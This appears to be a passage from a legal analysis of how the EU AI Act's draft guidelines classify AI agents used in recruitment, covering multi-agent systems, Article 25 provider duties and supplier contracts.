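The agent's tool list can also be evidence of its purpose. A provider that excludes recruitment from the agent's purpose but offers a ready-made connector to a popular applicant database undermines that exclusion. Blocking connections to personnel systems supports the exclusion, because it makes the high-risk use harder. The draft doesn't require such a block, but a block would be much more convincing than a sentence in the terms of service.

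A provider could challenge the Commission's reasoning in court by arguing that it never specified recruitment. The draft accepts that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, yet it uses foreseeability to decide what a vague purpose includes. The Commission's reading is still sensible, because otherwise a provider could avoid the high-risk rules by describing its product vaguely.

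This reading gives providers a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses. The draft covers 25 uses under Annex III, counting critical infrastructure as one. A provider that excluded none of them would need a hazard analysis, suitable data and test thresholds for each. Testing them all at 3,000 runs per use would take 75,000 runs, and some biometric uses might also need a notified body. Most providers of general agents will probably exclude most of the list, so customers who want those uses will have to deal with the consequences.

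### Looking up an applicant or judging one

Connecting the agent to the applicant database does not automatically make it high-risk, because some uses of applicants' data are exempt. In the draft's chapter on Annex III, the European Commission gives examples close to what the office agent might do:

| Use | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Organise information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
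| Confirm a professional accreditation in an official register | Exempt |
| Arrange interview times | Exempt |
| Search CV databases by criteria such as years of experience, and produce a shortlist | High-risk |
| Score applicants' answers and rank them for interview | High-risk |
| Check applicants' backgrounds and flag problems such as employment gaps | High-risk |

The main difference is whether the output evaluates applicants or materially influences the decision about them. An applicant's phone number does neither, while a list of the five best applicants does both. A request for everyone with five years' relevant experience is harder to classify. It resembles the exempt phone number search if the agent only matches a number in a database field, but it is closer to shortlisting if the agent reads the CVs and decides which jobs count as relevant.

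The same read-only connection supports all these requests, and a recruiter can move from one to another within a minute. A tool manifest entry such as "reads applicant records" therefore isn't enough to determine whether the use is high-risk.

An agent that ranks job candidates is still high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. According to the draft, human involvement can help show that a task is only procedural or preparatory, but a provider can't make a system low-risk simply by requiring it.

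### One directing agent and three others

An agent can also pass parts of a task to other agents. Suppose the office agent directs three others. One copies details from CVs into fixed fields, one checks qualifications in official registers, and one arranges interviews. The office agent then ranks the applicants. Each of the three, taken alone, would resemble one of the draft's exempt examples.

The Commission's draft classifies several AI systems as one if they form a more complex system and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. It applies this to agents that coordinate through linked actions, and the stated aim is to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into parts. The CV reader and the qualification checker both feed the ranking, so they belong to the high-risk system. The scheduler could stay outside, because the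 draft keeps the exemption for procedural functions that are genuinely separable and don't feed the decision.

Another, stricter paragraph of the draft denies the exemption to a system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", apparently even if that system has no influence on the decision. Read literally, this would include the scheduler. A narrower reading that excludes the scheduler fits the Commission's aim better, because it would be hard to hide a ranking in a system that only receives the finished shortlist.

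In this example, the provider needs one high-risk assessment whether the four agents count as one system or four, because only the ranking agent would be high-risk alone. But the assessment covers more if they count as one system, because it must include each agent's errors and how those errors combine. If the agents were separate systems, the ranking agent's provider might treat the CV reader's output as an ordinary input and examine it less closely.

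Suppose the CV reader garbles 1% of applications, the checker wrongly rejects 1% of qualifications and the ranking agent misjudges 2% of applicants. If these errors are independent, at least one of them affects about 4% of applicants, or about eight out of 200. Each agent could meet a 2% error limit on its own while the combined system exceeded it.

The boundary also affects which people the assessor considers. An assessment of the scheduler alone might cover only the five shortlisted applicants, but one of the combined system has to cover all 200, including anyone who missed the shortlist because the CV reader lost half their work history.

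Assessment takes more work if the agents are interchangeable. An office agent that can choose any three helpers from a list of ten has 120 possible teams. The provider can't realistically assess each one, so it needs enforced limits on what any helper may receive and return, similar to the admission rule for tools an agent finds while running. Sharing a component also adds work. If ten companies build recruitment products around the same CV reader, each company's assessment has to cover it, even though its developer may not be the provider of any of the products.

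Exchanging messages does not by itself make two agents one system. For example, an applicant's agent might write the CV that an employer's agent reads. The Commission places tools that help candidates tailor their CVs outside the recruitment category because the candidate, not the employer, controls them. The provider of the employer's system must still treat text from such agents as a possible hazard, but it doesn't have to assess the agents themselves.

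In comments published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the lawyer Horion welcomed the single-system rule and said that classification must reflect the combined impact of the system "as deployed". That principle is good but hard to follow when a customer assembles the system, because the draft expects the provider to classify a system before putting it on the market or into service. If an employer combines agents from four suppliers, the suppliers may all be unaware of the combination. The single-system rule would make the result high-risk without identifying its provider.

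### When a customer becomes the provider

Article 25(1) of the Act can give a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party a provider's duties in three situations:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

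If the office agent's provider clearly excluded recruitment, an employer that uses the agent to rank applicants falls under the rule on changed purposes. Once the high-risk rules apply, the employer would have to complete a full conformity assessment, even though its recruiters may regard this use as a search. An employer could also become the provider of the specialised recruitment agent by adding the social-media search tool, which would probably be a substantial modification.

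It is less clear when an employer has changed the purpose. The Act ties the intended purpose to the provider's material, which the employer doesn't write. A company policy of screening applicants with the agent would be strong evidence of a change, as would a saved instruction to rank them. A single request from one recruiter would be weaker evidence, especially if the employer had forbidden such requests. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that will explain all three situations in more detail.

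In the meantime, an employer would do well to decide before connecting the database, because afterwards the only difference between a lookup and a ranking may be how a recruiter words a request.

An employer that becomes the provider may lack the information it needs. Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to cooperate, supply information and give reasonable technical access, but not if it clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. The exclusion that makes the employer responsible can therefore also remove its right to that help.

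This is fair to a company that sold a note-taking agent in good faith and never agreed to support recruitment. But the employer may be unable to complete an honest assessment if it can't see the agent's instructions or earlier test results, so it would often do better to buy a product made for recruitment. This would also avoid duplicate work. If 1,000 employers repurposed the same office agent, each would have to assess a nearly identical system, whereas a provider that sold a recruitment version could do a single assessment.

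### What suppliers owe by contract

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and companies that supply AI systems, tools, services, components or processes used in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. For the applicant database, it might require the database company to describe what each tool call returns, give notice before changing that output and keep query logs for an investigation.

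The model supplier also has separate duties. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the model and the AI system are each regulated. The table shows how responsibility would be divided if the office agent's provider had clearly excluded recruitment and the employer used the agent for it anyway.

| Party | What it knows best | Main responsibility |
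|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | How the model performs across many uses | Document the model for companies that build on it |
| Office agent's provider | The agent's instructions, standard tools and tests | Transparency rules, but probably no duty to help with the high-risk use |
| Database company | What the connector reads and returns | A written agreement with the employer |
| Employer | The vacancies, the applicants and how recruiters use the results | The duties of both provider and deployer |

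Article 25(4) mentions suppliers of AI systems, so the employer could argue that the office agent's provider also owes it an agreement. But that reading would largely defeat the exemption for providers that clearly exclude high-risk uses.

Many tool operators have no duty under Article 25(4), which exempts anyone who makes tools other than general-purpose AI models available to the public under a free and open-source licence. The developer of an open-source calendar connector therefore does not need an agreement with the employer, even if the agent depends on the connector. A company that charges to run the same connector on its own servers is probably not exempt, because its customer is buying a service as well as using open-source code.

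Other operators have no supply relationship with the provider. An agent may read a public website or query a professional register whose operator has never heard of the employer. Run-time discovery makes this more common, because the agent can find and call a new service in seconds, before anyone could negotiate a contract.

The rule also doesn't apply to a supplier while the office agent is used only for notes and files, because the agent's connectors are not yet part of a high-risk system. If a customer later starts using the agent to rank applicants, the database company may not find out unless the customer tells it.

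Even where the duty applies, a small employer has little power to negotiate with a large model company. Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model contract terms, which could help. Where no agreement is possible, the provider has to rely on limits that its own software enforces.

### Do the Act's concepts fit agents?

The Commission holds that existing concepts can cover agents if it explains how to apply them. The draft guidelines support this view fairly well because they give usable answers on general-purpose products, disclaimers and linked agents without a legal definition of an agent. The Commission can also update the guidelines and add uses that meet the Act's conditions to Annex III without a full new law.

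For the applicant database, this approach identifies a responsible party in most cases. The provider is responsible if it advertised the office agent for any task, and the employer is responsible if it adopted the agent for screening despite the provider's clear exclusion of recruitment. The approach is weakest when one employee makes an unplanned request, because the draft doesn't explain whether that changes the system's purpose.

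Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that three of the Act's assumptions become fragile with agents: that a system has a meaningful boundary at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that different actors have clearly separate roles. They consider the Act's approach arguably appropriate for traditional AI, and even for generative AI.

They illustrate the difficulty with an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending machine in its office. The agent lost money, sold metal cubes below cost and proposed delivering products in person wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic repeated the experiment months later with better models and oversight tools, and the agent did much better in Anthropic's own offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

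The contrast between the two offices is evidence that good results in one workplace may not carry over to another. It is weaker evidence about the Act, because running a vending machine is not a high-risk use and a few trials can't show how often agents fail.

All three assumptions are harder to maintain in the applicant database case. The system's boundary changes when the personnel department connects the database, a single request creates the risk of discrimination, and the employer may take on a provider's duties without realising it. If the office agent's provider also developed the model, supervision would apparently pass from the AI Office to a national authority once the employer became the provider. This supports Gardhouse and colleagues' argument that agents complicate the division of enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities.

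The Act's more serious weakness is that responsibility can fall on the party with the least information about the agent, though the case does not show that the Act leaves nobody responsible. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that agents widen existing differences in what model suppliers, system providers and deployers know. Better guidance could clarify an employer's duties, but it would not give the employer the original provider's test results.

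The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, was similarly critical of the technical standards. Nannini and colleagues quote its conclusion that the standards under development "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". That report predates the draft guidelines, so it doesn't assess them. It is also not fully independent support for *Regulating AI Agents*, because two of that article's three authors work at The Future Society.

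Faroldi objects that a general agent has no stable purpose from which to assess risk. This is convincing for the office agent as sold, because its provider can't list everyone whom an agent for "any office task" might harm. The objection is much weaker once the employer starts using it to rank applicants, because that use is specific enough for an ordinary hazard analysis. But this purpose appears after the sale, and the provider, who knows the agent best, may never hear about it.

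Nannini and colleagues propose starting from an inventory of what the agent does. They argue that an agent's regulatory profile depends on the domain it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, and much less on its internal design. Their comparison of common types of agent shows that actions alone don't determine the profile. A sales agent that selects promising customers, writes to them and schedules meetings acts much like a recruitment agent that ranks applicants, writes to them and schedules interviews. Only the recruitment agent is high-risk by default, because of how its decisions affect the people involved.

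An inventory would work well when the personnel department connects the applicant database. The new entry would show a system containing job applications and a new group of affected people, which should prompt the employer to check the classification before anyone uses the connection. The inventory could also show that the database company has no agreement with the employer.

An inventory limited to external actions can miss that an agent is ranking job applicants. The agent may only read some records and show five names to a recruiter, and the inventory would look the same if the agent had looked up five phone numbers. Each entry therefore also needs to state what people may use the output to decide. Nobody can list in advance every action of an agent that can browse any website or find new tools, so its inventory has to cover classes of action and the limits on each.

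A complete inventory can't replace the legal test, because the Commission still classifies systems by intended purpose. The inventory's best use is to prompt someone to check that purpose before the agent uses a new connection. The office agent's software could block each connection until an administrator records whose data it would provide and which decisions the agent may support. If the administrator entered "job applicants" and "shortlisting", the software could keep the connection blocked until the employer had an assessment. This would not catch a false answer, but it would make the administrator consider the purpose before the agent ranked anyone.
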